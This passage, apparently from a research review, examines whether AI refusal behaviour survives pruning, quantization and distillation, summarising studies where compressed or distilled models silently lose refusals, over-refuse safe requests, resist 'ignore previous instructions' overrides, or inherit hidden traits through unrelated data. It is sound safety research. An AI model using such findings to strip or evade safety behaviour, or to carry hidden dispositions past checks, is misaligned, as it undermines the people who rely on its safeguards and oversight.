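Researchers can easily remove refusal, but this is evidence against the claim that intent outlasts competence only if competence is harder to remove. Far fewer studies have tested this, but they suggest that some abilities are just as easy to remove. *Math Neurosurgery* (2024) ranked the weights of a one-billion-parameter Llama model by their importance to mathematics and excluded those that other tasks also needed. The remaining weights, 1.5 to 1.8 per cent of the total, accounted for nearly all of the model's mathematical performance. When the researchers deleted them, the model's mathematical answers became incoherent, while its other abilities declined about as much as they did when the researchers deleted weights at random.

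So mathematical ability appears to be concentrated in at least as small a share of the weights as safety is. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in size and generation and the two groups ranked weights differently. But it shows that abilities other than safe behaviour can also depend critically on a small share of the weights.

General ability can depend on an even smaller part of the model. Earlier research found that some models have a few "super weights" that are critical to their performance, and *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms this for the one-billion and seven-billion versions of OLMo, an open family of models. But removing the largest weights from a Gemma and a Qwen model did no harm. If model families differ this much in how they store general ability, they may differ as much in how they store safety, so the figure of 3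 per cent, which comes from Llama 2 alone, may not apply to other families.

A fair comparison would look for refusal and several abilities in the same model by the same method, remove equal shares of the weights each relies on, and repeat the test with random deletions. It would also have to allow for the fact that a model can still refuse when instructed to after losing its refusal direction, as Llama 2 did, but can't do mathematics without its mathematical weights.

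Pruning could weaken refusal by accident. An engineer who chooses which weights to delete by their effect on ordinary sample text might delete a disproportionate number of the safety-critical ones, because ordinary answers don't especially depend on them. Wei and colleagues' results don't show how many would be deleted. The researchers excluded only the weights that ranked highest for general ability, so the ones they identified as safety-critical could still rank high enough to be kept when an engineer deletes half the model.

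## Experiments with quantized and pruned models: refusal against capability

Engineers who quantize or prune a model usually aren't trying to change how it responds to harmful requests. To find out whether refusal outlasts ability when the damage targets neither, an experimenter has to measure both in the same compressed model. Most of the experiments described here use quantization, and several measure ability mainly by perplexity. A perplexity of 5 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens.

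### Compressing the model's working memory

While a language model reads and writes, each layer stores two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, for every token. This key-value cache lets the model refer back to earlier text without processing it again. In long conversations the cache takes up most of the memory, so engineers often quantize it but not the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested how this affects refusal in eleven chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights.

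The main measure is the share of a model's original refusals that turn into compliance. The table also gives the overall refusal rate on the same 520 harmful requests, which reflects changes from compliance to refusal as well.

| Model and cache precision | Perplexity | Original refusals lost | Overall refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 5.22 to 5.37 | 15.2% | 63.1% to 61.9% |
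| Yi-1.5-9B, 3 bits | 5.30 to 6.66 | 20.1% | 91.9% to 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B, 3 bits | 7.73 to 11.72 | 0.8% | 99.0% to 98.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 6.43 to 30.96 | 1.7% | 93.1% to 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 6.86 to 62.12 | 51.6% | 93.8% to 47.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, 4 bits | 6.52 to 44,985 | 90.3% | 99.0% to 10.0% |

Mistral-7B is the paper's leading example of a silent failure. After compression, its perplexity is only 1.03 times the original's, but it complies with 15.2 per cent of the requests it used to refuse. The original model refused 328 of the 520 requests, and the compressed one complies with 50 of those. Its overall refusal rate hardly changes, though, so it must also refuse about 44 requests that the original answered. Compression mainly changed which requests the model refuses, rather than weakening refusal in general. That could still be dangerous if the 50 requests it now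 answers are worse than the 44 it now refuses.

Yi-1.5-9B is a better example of refusal failing first. At 3 bits, its perplexity rises by about a quarter and its refusal rate falls by 17 points. It refuses safe requests no more often than before, so it has become more compliant. Gemma keeps nearly all its refusals at the same precision, even though its perplexity rises by half.

LLaMA-3.1, by contrast, seems to lose competence before it loses refusal. At 3 bits its perplexity is almost five times normal, but it loses only 1.7 per cent of its refusals. However, it also refuses more harmless requests. On 250 safe requests that merely sound alarming, its refusal rate rises from 7.6 to 30.4 per cent. On a second set of harmful requests, it stops refusing 12 per cent of the requests it originally refused, while its overall refusal rate rises from 65.3 to 76.6 per cent. At least part of what survives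 is a general readiness to decline, so the small loss of refusals is weaker evidence of intent than it first appears.

Qwen-2.5-7B loses refusal and ability together. At 6 bits its perplexity is already above 1,800, and its score on a test of following instructions has fallen from 69.5 to 16.8 per cent. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B loses only 0.2 per cent of its refusals at 4 bits, and its perplexity rises from 3.71 to 4.09. Mistral's 24-billion-weight model also withstands 4 bits better than the 7-billion one. Chen and colleagues found that larger models tolerate more random damage to their weights, and these results suggest that they also tolerate more damage to the cache, in both ability and refusal.

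At 2 bits, all eleven models refuse many more safe requests and comply with many unsafe ones. Yi-1.5-9B refuses 85.2 per cent of safe requests, up from 2.0 per cent, and complies with 54.9 per cent of the unsafe ones it used to refuse. Even assuming it now refuses every unsafe request it used to answer, it refuses only 58 per cent of all unsafe requests, a lower rate than for safe ones. Xu and colleagues say the models lose the ability to discriminate. A model in this state isn't choosing to help with harm in any useful sense, because it can't tell which requests are harmful.

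### Why a weak signal is easily lost

Refusal can fail before perplexity rises much, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because the activations that control refusal are weak compared with the rest. Let *h* be the list of *d* activations at some point in the model, and let *s* be the part of *h* that lies along the *r* directions relevant to safety. They define the energy-concentration ratio as

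α = (|*s*|² / *r*) / (|*h*|² / *d*)

The ratio α is the average energy, or squared activation, per safety-relevant direction divided by the average over all directions. If rounding adds equally strong noise in every direction, the signal-to-noise ratio in the safety-relevant directions is α times the overall ratio.

Suppose a model has 4,000 activations with an average energy of 1, and rounding adds noise with an energy of 0.01 in each direction. Overall, the signal is 100 times as strong as the noise, so the model still predicts text well. If the one direction that controls refusal has an energy of 0.01, then α is 0.01 and the refusal signal is only as strong as the noise. If α is 0.001, the noise is ten times as strong as the refusal signal.

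The claim that safety features are 100 to 1,000 times more exposed to noise is based on these two values of α. Xu and colleagues did not measure the values, but assumed them because they would explain the gap between perplexity and refusal. Depending on few directions doesn't by itself make refusal vulnerable, since a single direction with above-average energy would be better protected than most. Any ability that depended on a few weak directions would be just as exposed as refusal, and its loss could also fail to show up in perplexity.

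Another cause has more direct evidence: the quantizer often uses one scale for many activations. At 4 bits it has 16 levels, so 15 steps, to cover the whole range. If the most variable activation ranges over 150 units, each step is 10 units. An activation that ranges over only 4 units then rounds to at most two values, and most of its information is lost. With its own scale, its steps would be about 0.27 units.

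Xu and colleagues reduced Gemma's loss of refusals at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.7 per cent by giving each group of 64 activations its own scale, which used about 3 per cent more memory. They reduced Qwen-2.5-7B's loss at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent by keeping the cache of the first two layers at 16 bits. No single fix worked for every model. Mixing the activations before rounding, to spread out extreme values, eliminated Gemma's losses at 2 bits but raised Qwen's from 80.2 to 92.4 per cent.

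Whether refusal survives depends on more than the number of bits. Qwen lost 0.2 per cent of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit rounding, but 30.3 per cent with a different 8-bit format that is available in ordinary serving software. The repairs show that much of the damage comes from the method of rounding. They don't show that refusal is unusually fragile, because they may restore general ability as well.

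### One rounding error among many

Rounding a model's weights might change refusal because of how far the weights move or because of the direction they move in. If distance is the cause, any equally large disturbance should have a similar effect. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested this on three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting the data for them, but the plans are recorded in a private repository rather than a public registry.

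Each model also had an 8-bit copy as a control, which predicted text almost as well as the original. In one test, only 7 to 35 per cent of the 8-bit copies' replies matched the originals token for token, and the automatic judge gave a different verdict on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts. But the changes went in both directions, and the overall rates moved by no more than 1.2 points. Almost any disturbance will therefore cause some lost refusals. Mistral-7B lost 50 refusals but gained 44, which is poor evidence that its refusal weakened. These changes do show a larger disturbance than at 8 bits, where Mistral lost only 2.7 per cent of its refusals.

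Kaya found two shifts in opposite directions at 4 bits. In the first test, the experimenter supplied the opening words of a compliant reply and the model continued from there. The original Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content for 18.0 per cent of requests, and the 4-bit copy for 24.2 per cent. By Kaya's own labels, the increase was 19.4 points instead of 6.2, with a wide margin of error. It was larger partly because Kaya counted replies that had clearly begun to comply when the length limit cut them off. The other two models showed no significant change.

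In the second test, the models chose how to begin their replies. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 held-out harmful prompts, and the 4-bit copy's rate was 10.3 percentage points lower. The 4-bit copy also refused 15.2 per cent of harmless requests written in a similar style, compared with 9.5 per cent for the original, but it refused plainly worded safe requests no more often. The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory and the effect could be due to chance, but it suggests that the model became more likely to refuse prompts written in that style rather than better at recognising harm.

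Neither shift followed the general loss of quality. Llama's text prediction worsened the least of the three models, by 0.038 nats per token, yet it had the largest shift in the second test. Another 4-bit format raised Qwen2.5-3B's loss by 0.265 nats, nearly twice as much as the standard format, but left its behaviour in the first test almost unchanged. Kaya measured ability only by how well the copies predicted the original's replies to harmless prompts, so a mathematics test might have given a different result.

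The rounding error is the difference between each rounded weight and the original. To separate the effect of the errors' direction from that of their size, Kaya built models with altered versions of them. Three models had the same errors shuffled among neighbouring weights, and three had random noise of the same overall size. Another had every error reversed, so a weight that had gone up by 0.01 went down by 0.01 instead. One more had the errors halved, and another had them doubled. The table shows how many points each change added to the compliance rate.

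| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, first test | Llama-3.2-3B, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The effects of the six shuffled and random errors averaged close to zero, so a disturbance of this size doesn't by itself make either model more or less compliant. The mirrored errors pushed the models in the opposite direction from the actual rounding. Neither mirrored effect differed significantly from zero, but both differed clearly from the effect of the actual rounding. Larger versions of the actual error had larger effects in the same direction. The direction of each shift therefore depended on the specific pattern of rounding errors, not their overall size.

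A simple linear approximation explains the results. Suppose raising one weight by 0.01 makes the model comply with one more request in a hundred, and raising another by 0.01 makes it comply with one fewer. If rounding raises the first weight and lowers the second by that amount, compliance rises by two percentage points, and the opposite errors reduce it by two. Either can happen, because the rounding rule favors neither compliance nor refusal. Doubling both errors doubles the effect, while shuffling many such errors among the weights makes most of their effects cancel.

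Some individual shuffled and random errors had much larger effects than the averages suggest, moving Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. The three shuffled versions averaged −4.8, almost half the actual shift, so part of Llama's shift may come from something that shuffling preserves. Kaya ran the full set of controls only for the two combinations of model and test that had shifted. Picking the largest shifts would tend to select unusually influential rounding errors, even if rounding were just another random disturbance.

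An effect that averages zero in these experiments could still lower refusal in practice. In Kaya's two cases, refusal could rise or fall, because the original models complied with 18 and 45 per cent of the prompts. But if a model refuses 99 requests in a hundred, flipping 5 per cent of its decisions at random will remove about five refusals and add almost none. The same applies to an ability on which a model scores nearly 100 per cent, so refusal and ability can be compared fairly only on tests where they start at similar levels.

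Perplexity would also be a poor indicator of such changes. Applying half of Llama's rounding error raised its loss by only 0.005 nats per token, or about half a per cent in perplexity, but its compliance rate fell by 5.8 percentage points.

Kaya's average over random errors fits an earlier result by Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that random changes to a model's weights leave its average safety intact within a "safety basin", which is a region of weights, like Chen and colleagues' basin. Because the finding concerns averages, a particular rounding error can still change refusal noticeably inside the basin.

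Kaya also cites Wu and colleagues (2026), who studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks the margins of a model's decisions instead of adding random noise to them, and that it affects some kinds of decision more than others. If a model's score for refusing is 2 units above its score for complying and rounding halves the gap, the model still refuses, but a shift of just over 1 unit toward complying now changes its decision. This could explain how a compressed model passes an ordinary test of refusal and fails a harder one. The refusals with the smallest margins in the original model would fail first, as another study cited by Kaya found.

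### Pruning as a larger disturbance

Pruning also adds an error to the weights, since deleting a weight changes it by its full value. In Kaya's two models, 4-bit rounding typically produced an error about 9 per cent as large as the weights, with both measured as the square root of the sum of squares. Deleting a random tenth of the weights produces an error of about 32 per cent, because √0.1 is 0.32. If the weights follow a normal distribution, even deleting the smallest half produces an error of about 27 per cent, almost three times that of ordinary 4-bit rounding.

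This helps explain why both safety and accuracy fell when Wei and colleagues deleted a random tenth of the weights, but it gives no reason to expect one to survive compression better than the other.

The most direct evidence on both safety and performance comes from von Rad and colleagues, who found that compressed models, some of them pruned, could lose safety while keeping their performance. Pruning experiments could also use controls like Kaya's, comparing a pruned model with others whose weights have changed by the same amount in different patterns. This would test whether deleting weights is especially harmful to refusal.

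### Which is lost first

Compressed models lose refusal and capability in no fixed order. Some stop refusing but keep their capability, some lose capability but still refuse, and some refuse more than the original model.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) covers 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit quantization methods. With Q4_K_M, another popular 4-bit format, refusal as scored by an automatic judge changed by less than 3 points in all six models.

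Kadadekar's quality scores are a weak measure of competence because they mostly reflect how closely a reply resembles a reference text. In the worst case, a GPTQ copy of a one-billion-weight Llama model, refusal fell by 68 points while quality rose by 8.5. Rounding the model's weights is unlikely to have improved it that much. The result shows that this kind of quality check can miss a collapse in refusal, but it doesn't show that the model kept its skills.

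The refusal direction barely changed in the quantized models, with a cosine similarity above 0.97, even where refusal had collapsed. The presence of the direction is therefore not enough to tell whether a model will refuse. Kaya likewise found that rounding could move activations along this direction without changing the model's behavior.

The two studies also report different results for what looks like the same compressed model. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B refused 22.7 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with harmful prompts about as often as the original. The studies used different prompts, and the two copies may also have different rounding errors, since engineers can apply AWQ with different settings or sample text. A result for one copy may not hold for another with the same name.

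Models compressed the same way can also differ in whether ability or safety declines more. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits. They measured ability on 11 tasks and safety on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. With OSTQuant, one of the better existing methods, Llama 3.1's ability score fell from 68.0 to 65.3 per cent and its safety score from 62.6 to 57.5. The pre-trained version of the model had scored 50.3 on safety, so quantization removed about two fifths of what later training had added. Llama 2 lost proportionally more ability than safety, with its ability score falling from 62.3 to 60.2 and its safety score from 50.0 to 48.9. With the simplest rounding method, both scores collapsed in both models.

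Quantization methods are usually designed to match the original model's outputs closely overall. Wee and colleagues added a second objective, which pushes the compressed model away from the pre-trained version on the tokens where the pre-trained and chat versions differ most. This raised Llama 3.1's safety score from 57.5 to 60.1 per cent and left its ability score at 65.5. At least some of the loss of safety therefore came from what the engineers chose to preserve.

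In other experiments, knowledge fell further than safe behaviour. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, reduced Llama 3.1's weights to 2 bits with a method called AQLM. The model's score on SafetyBench, the knowledge test, dropped from 73.9 to 59.8 per cent, while the share of its replies that a judge considered safe dropped only from 93.1 to 89.0 per cent. The difference is much smaller on other scales. The log-odds fell by 0.64 for knowledge and 0.50 for safe replies, and the failure rate rose by a little over half on both tests. The result therefore only mildly favours the idea that a safe disposition outlasts knowledge.

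They also tested a version of the same model from which someone had deliberately removed the refusal direction. It still averaged 73.9 per cent on safety knowledge, but only 63.3 per cent of its replies were safe. Removing the direction thus reduced safe behaviour and left the knowledge intact, whereas severe rounding did more damage to the knowledge. The rounding result is more relevant to ordinary compression, although it depends on the method. Kharinaev and colleagues found that, at 4 bits, the method that best preserved Llama's safe replies was the worst for a Mistral model.

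A model's recognition of danger may also survive compression better than its reluctance to help. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) used a method that estimates from a model's activations which words it is ready to produce. They counted how many of these words related to danger and refusal just before each reply began. Their score is the probability that a dangerous request evokes more such words than a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits hardly changed the score in any of six models. At 4 bits, the score fell clearly only in the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, from 0.895 to about 0.85.

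Words related to compliance changed more. In all three standard Qwen3 models, 4-bit quantization shifted these words toward dangerous requests by about 0.04 to 0.05 on the same scale. Yet the rate of harmful replies fell from 20.4 to 18.8 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B and from 6.7 to 5.4 per cent in Qwen3-8B, and stayed at 4.8 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Prosvirnin and colleagues note that Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that compression can strengthen or weaken refusal, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or improves trustworthiness compared with coarser compression.

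Prosvirnin and colleagues regard the growing readiness to comply as the main weakness of quantized models. That conclusion is uncertain because the models' behaviour did not change, and their wording could also reflect a different style of polite refusal. If the wording does show greater willingness to comply, the models still detect danger and refuse, but by a smaller margin. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding, and it would mean that counting refusals right after compression overstates how much more pressure the disposition to refuse could withstand.

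## Experiments with distilled students: what passes from the teacher

Distillation is the step in Christiano's plan that has to preserve intent, so experiments on distilled students test the claim most directly. But a student can be less safe than its teacher for several reasons. It may never have learned the teacher's good intent because the training examples didn't show it. It may have started with good intent of its own that the new training eroded. Or it may have learned to produce the teacher's safe answers without acquiring whatever led the teacher to give them.

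Telling whether a student lost a behavior or never learned it requires comparing the student with itself before distillation. In most of these experiments, the student was a small model that could already write, and often already refused harmful requests, before distillation. If it refused such requests then and complies afterwards, it has lost that behavior, but if neither it nor its training examples ever refused anything, there was no refusal behavior to lose. It is harder to detect a student that has copied its teacher's behavior without the intent behind it, because it may pass ordinary tests and fail only on unfamiliar requests.

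### Refusal worn away by harmless examples

*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026) used three pairs of chat models whose developers had already trained them to refuse harmful requests. A Llama with eight billion weights taught one with three billion, a Gemma with nine billion taught one with two billion, and a Qwen with seven billion taught one with three billion. The students trained on Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 harmless instructions with reference answers. Each student learned partly from those answers and partly from the probabilities its teacher gave to each possible next token.

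The researchers also varied the format of the training examples. Some students trained on plain text and others on a chat template, which adds special markers to each message to show whether the user or the assistant is speaking. In the main tests, all students received requests in the chat format. The table shows the share of harmful requests each student complied with on two tests. The utility score measures how much a student's answers to harmless instructions overlap with reference answers.

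| Student | Harmful compliance, SORRY-Bench | Harmful compliance, HarmBench | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before distillation | 26.7% | 12.2% | 19.8 |
| Llama, plain-text training | 27.4% | 29.8% | 24.8 |
| Llama, chat training | 30.9% | 39.8% | 29.0 |
| Gemma, before distillation | 16.0% | 11.6% | 22.4 |
| Gemma, plain-text training | 19.2% | 14.3% | 23.6 |
| Gemma, chat training | 51.4% | 19.6% | 30.2 |
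| Qwen, before distillation | 36.3% | 17.7% | 22.5 |
| Qwen, plain-text training | 34.9% | 17.8% | 24.0 |
| Qwen, chat training | 41.0% | 30.8% | 29.0 |

All three students trained in the chat format became more compliant with harmful requests, although nothing in their training data was harmful. The result bears on robustness, since training on something unrelated weakened the students' existing inclination to refuse. It provides little evidence about whether a teacher's intent passes to a student, because the teachers had no occasion to refuse anything.

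The teacher is not clearly the cause either. When Budathoki and colleagues trained students on the same reference answers in the chat format with no teacher, Gemma complied with 53.2 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests and Qwen with 31.9 per cent of the HarmBench ones, about as many as with a teacher. Compliance was much higher with a teacher only for Llama on HarmBench, at 39.8 per cent compared with 22.5 per cent without one.

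Safety was more sensitive to the format than utility was. When half of Gemma's examples used the chat format, its utility score was 29.6 and it complied with 38.9 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests. Converting the other half raised utility by only 0.6 but harmful compliance by 12.4 points. The comparison slightly overstates ability, because a student that trains on reference answers learns to write in their style, which raises the overlap score even if the student hasn't become more capable.

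Budathoki and colleagues recommend training on plain text and deploying the student in the chat format. Their tests suggest that this partly moves the problem to plain-text requests. When they put the SORRY-Bench requests to the models in plain text, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the original. Compliance rose from 35.2 to 50.6 per cent for Llama and from 44.9 to 57.7 per cent for Qwen. A student can therefore keep refusing in one format and refuse much less in another, which would be odd if it refused in order to protect people.

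They also regard the student's format as the main cause of the damage, but the combination of teacher and student formats seems to matter more. In Llama and Gemma, the chat format raised harmful compliance by at most 2.3 points when only the student used it, and by less than one point when only the teacher did. The largest increases came when both used it, although Llama's compliance on HarmBench also rose by 17.6 points when both used plain text. Students may learn less from a teacher that uses a different format.

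Chat training turned the students' refusal direction well away from the original, to a cosine similarity of 0.53 in Gemma, 0.54 in Qwen and 0.75 in Llama. Plain-text training kept the similarity at 0.97 or above. But the plain-text Llama student complied with more than twice as many HarmBench requests as before, so a nearly unchanged direction didn't guarantee refusal, as was also true in quantized models.

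Distillation can also reduce safety even when it is meant to improve it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's responses to resist jailbreaks in many languages became easier to jailbreak. The paper attributes this to borderline examples in the data, weaknesses of the teacher that the students amplified, and students forgetting what they had known. Removing the borderline examples reduced the damage and made two of the models safer than before, though some loss of reasoning ability remained.

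### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights. It writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek also released six students with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, based on Qwen and Llama models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) explains that two of them learned by imitating about 800,000 examples of R1's output. R1 had gone through reinforcement learning with a reward model for safety, which DeepSeek had trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. There is no record of similar training for the students.

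Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, tested the 70-billion-parameter student alongside R1 and Llama 3.3, the safety-trained chat model the student was built from. The table gives the share of replies or conversations that an automatic judge rated safe.

| Test | Llama 3.3 (starting model) | R1 student | R1 (teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that break safety policies | 52.9% | 46.0% | 51.6% |
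| Help with cyberattacks | 27.1% | 22.3% | 7.4% |
| Misuse of a code interpreter | 70.4% | 43.2% | 49.6% |
| Phishing conversations | 4.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The student was less safe than Llama, its starting model, on every test. Zhou and colleagues suspect that training on R1's outputs weakened Llama's existing safety. That can't be the whole explanation for help with cyberattacks, where the teacher was far less safe than Llama and the student may have learned from its example. On safety policies and the code interpreter, the student was less safe than either model, so it didn't just become more like its teacher.

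The distilled model also picked up some of R1's skill at doing harm. Its social engineering in the phishing test scored 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 1.61 for Llama and 2.89 for R1. Both this skill and its readiness to help with cyberattacks moved about a quarter of the way from Llama's level to R1's. On the code interpreter, it went past R1. These figures don't show that skill and disposition pass to the student at consistently different rates.

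*Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese-language study of all six students, had more mixed results. It compared each student with a chat version of the model the student was based on. Averaged over the six pairs, accuracy at identifying risky content fell from 76.2 to 74.0 per cent and the refusal rate from 60.7 to 59.4 per cent, but the share of harmful replies also fell, from 5.6 to 3.1 per cent. Students with weak starting models tended to improve. The smallest student gave harmful replies to 7.1 per cent of requests, down from 15.8, while the 14-billion-parameter student went from none to 1.3 per cent and lost almost ten percentage points of accuracy.

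The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of the six students was 28 points, compared with 40 for the models they were measured against. That would make sense if all six had picked up some of the same teacher's traits, which would improve the worst students and harm the best.

The choice of baseline makes these changes hard to interpret. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* lists the starting points of the seven- and eight-billion-parameter students as Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which had no chat training, but Zhang and colleagues compared the students with the chat versions. If the listed starting points are right, these two students never had the chat versions' refusals, and their lower scores don't show that distillation removed anything. The 70-billion-parameter student is different, because Zhou and colleagues also give its starting point as a safety-trained chat model.

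R1 may also have had little good intent to pass on. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 responded harmfully to a substantial portion of unsafe prompts, and calls this unsurprising because R1 had not had extensive safety training. The paper also found some evidence that R1 was much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier chat model, although Zhou and colleagues found R1 the safer of the two in their tests on general safety policies. A student that imitates such a teacher on math and coding problems can become very capable without learning much about refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues later trained the whole R1 family on about 50,000 examples of safe answers and reasoning. Accuracy at identifying risk rose by 10.7 points with no marked loss of reasoning, so the students could evidently still learn to be safer.

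### Safe answers with unsafe reasoning

*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes training several of R1's students on R1's harmless responses to harmful requests, including the reasoning behind them. The students still complied with many harmful requests, which suggests that a lack of good examples was not the only problem.

This is because R1's reasoning contained five risky patterns even though its final answers were safe. One pattern was showing no awareness that the request might be harmful. Zhou and colleagues had noticed that the safety of R1's answer usually depends on its reasoning. R1 refuses if its reasoning covers the risk and concludes that the request is unsafe, but not if the risk never comes up. A student that learns to leave the risk out of its reasoning may therefore reproduce R1's safe answer to one request but give a harmful answer to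 the next. Removing every example with a risky pattern would have left only 6.6 per cent of the data, so the researchers looked for ways to get better reasoning from the teacher instead.

Suppose a new pharmacist learns from the case notes of an experienced one who never dispensed a dangerous combination of drugs. If the notes never mention interactions, the trainee can copy every prescription correctly and still poison a patient whose case is new.

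Deliberative alignment tries to avoid this by making the teacher reason explicitly about safety. The teacher, a reasoning model, receives a harmful or harmless request with the relevant safety policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. The developers then train the student on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy, so the student has to learn the policy from how the teacher used it. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested this method in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They used seven teachers with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, mostly models distilled from R1, and six students with 0.5 to 14 billion weights.

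Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were not reliably safer. Some strong teachers got poor results with certain students, even when both shared a base model. A teacher's lack of skill passed to its students more predictably than its degree of safety. When the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher trained the best student, Qwen2.5-14B, the student lost 48 to 57 per cent of its utility, measured on mathematics and general knowledge.

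One reason may be that the researchers used another model to filter out unsafe answers before training. The filter would have removed much of the difference in safety between teachers but left differences in the quality of their reasoning. The result shows that a more capable teacher doesn't guarantee a safer student, but it may understate how much an unsafe teacher could harm a student trained on its unfiltered answers.

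Pathmanathan and Huang traced the remaining unsafe answers to the original model, meaning the student before its training. When a student answered harmfully, both the probabilities it gave to each token and its internal representation of the reply were closer to the original model's. For many of the requests on which the students had failed, more than half of eight further attempts were safe. Choosing the attempt that least resembled the original model reduced successful attacks by an average of 28 to 35 per cent on three tests, but it also lowered the mathematics score by 8 per cent and the general knowledge score by 11 per cent.

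The student seems to have kept its older readiness to comply beneath the new caution, and that readiness still produced some of the answers. This shows that dispositions can survive distillation, but the one that survived here was the student's own, and it was worse than the new caution. In Budathoki and colleagues' experiment, the student started with the better disposition and partly lost it.

### What a fresh student leaves behind

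Developers can train a model to stop using dangerous knowledge, a process called unlearning, but the knowledge usually remains in the weights and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked what a student learns from a teacher that has been through unlearning.

They first showed that a model can retain knowledge that its behaviour doesn't reveal. They trained one model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two agreed almost perfectly. The bilingual model's outputs no longer showed any knowledge of Korean, but when the researchers trained it on Korean text again, it learned the language much faster than the English-only model did. A third model,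 trained from random weights to imitate the same predictions, behaved like the retrained bilingual model but learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

Lee and colleagues then took teachers that still had the hidden ability after ordinary unlearning, and trained a randomly initialized student of the same size on each teacher's outputs. The students copied what the teachers could visibly do but relearned the hidden ability much more slowly than the teachers did. The students relearned more slowly with all three unlearning methods, both for Korean and for multiplication and division. The effect was weaker when the unlearning had been done poorly. One arithmetic teacher still solved 6.8 per cent of the forbidden problems and had dropped to 62 per cent on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, and its student resisted relearning less than the others.

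A developer can also partly damage the unlearned model with random noise and then repair it by distillation from the undamaged version. More noise makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but the repair then takes more computing power. At the strongest setting, this method matched the robustness of a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, with 60 to 80 per cent as much computing power as the retraining.

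If a teacher's outputs never reveal a harmful ability, a student trained on them from random weights probably won't inherit it, which is good for safety. A hidden bad aim might disappear in the same way, though Lee and colleagues tested only abilities, mostly in small models. Good dispositions that never show in the outputs would be lost too. If a teacher would refuse to help rig an election but nobody raises the subject during distillation, the student can learn the refusal only by generalising from related cases. As the simplicity argument predicts, a compact aim that shows in nearly every answer is more likely to pass to the student than a scruple that rarely comes up.

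Distillation can even make a student's refusals firmer than its teacher's. In *DUET* (2026), the teacher was an ordinary model instructed to decline questions about Harry Potter, and the student learned to respond the same way without the instruction. When the researchers told each model to ignore any previous instructions, the teacher's refusals largely failed, while the student's held up much better. The teacher's refusal depended on an instruction in its input, which a user could override, while the student's had been trained into its weights. This difference doesn't show whether the student had better intentions.

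### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a student learns only what its teacher shows, but Alex Cloud and colleagues found an exception in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes their experiment. The researchers tell a teacher that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard every reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a copy of the same original model, which hasn't been told that it loves cats, on the remaining replies. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it names the cat more often than it did before training.

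The effect depends on what teacher and student have in common. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short geometric explanation. Suppose the teacher's weights lie at a distance *ε* from the original model's in a direction *d*, where *d* has a length of 1, and that training changes the student's weights by *δ*. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by

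|*δ*|² − 2*ε*(*δ* · *d*)

If *δ* points even slightly along *d*, and the step is small enough, this is negative and the student moves closer to the teacher.

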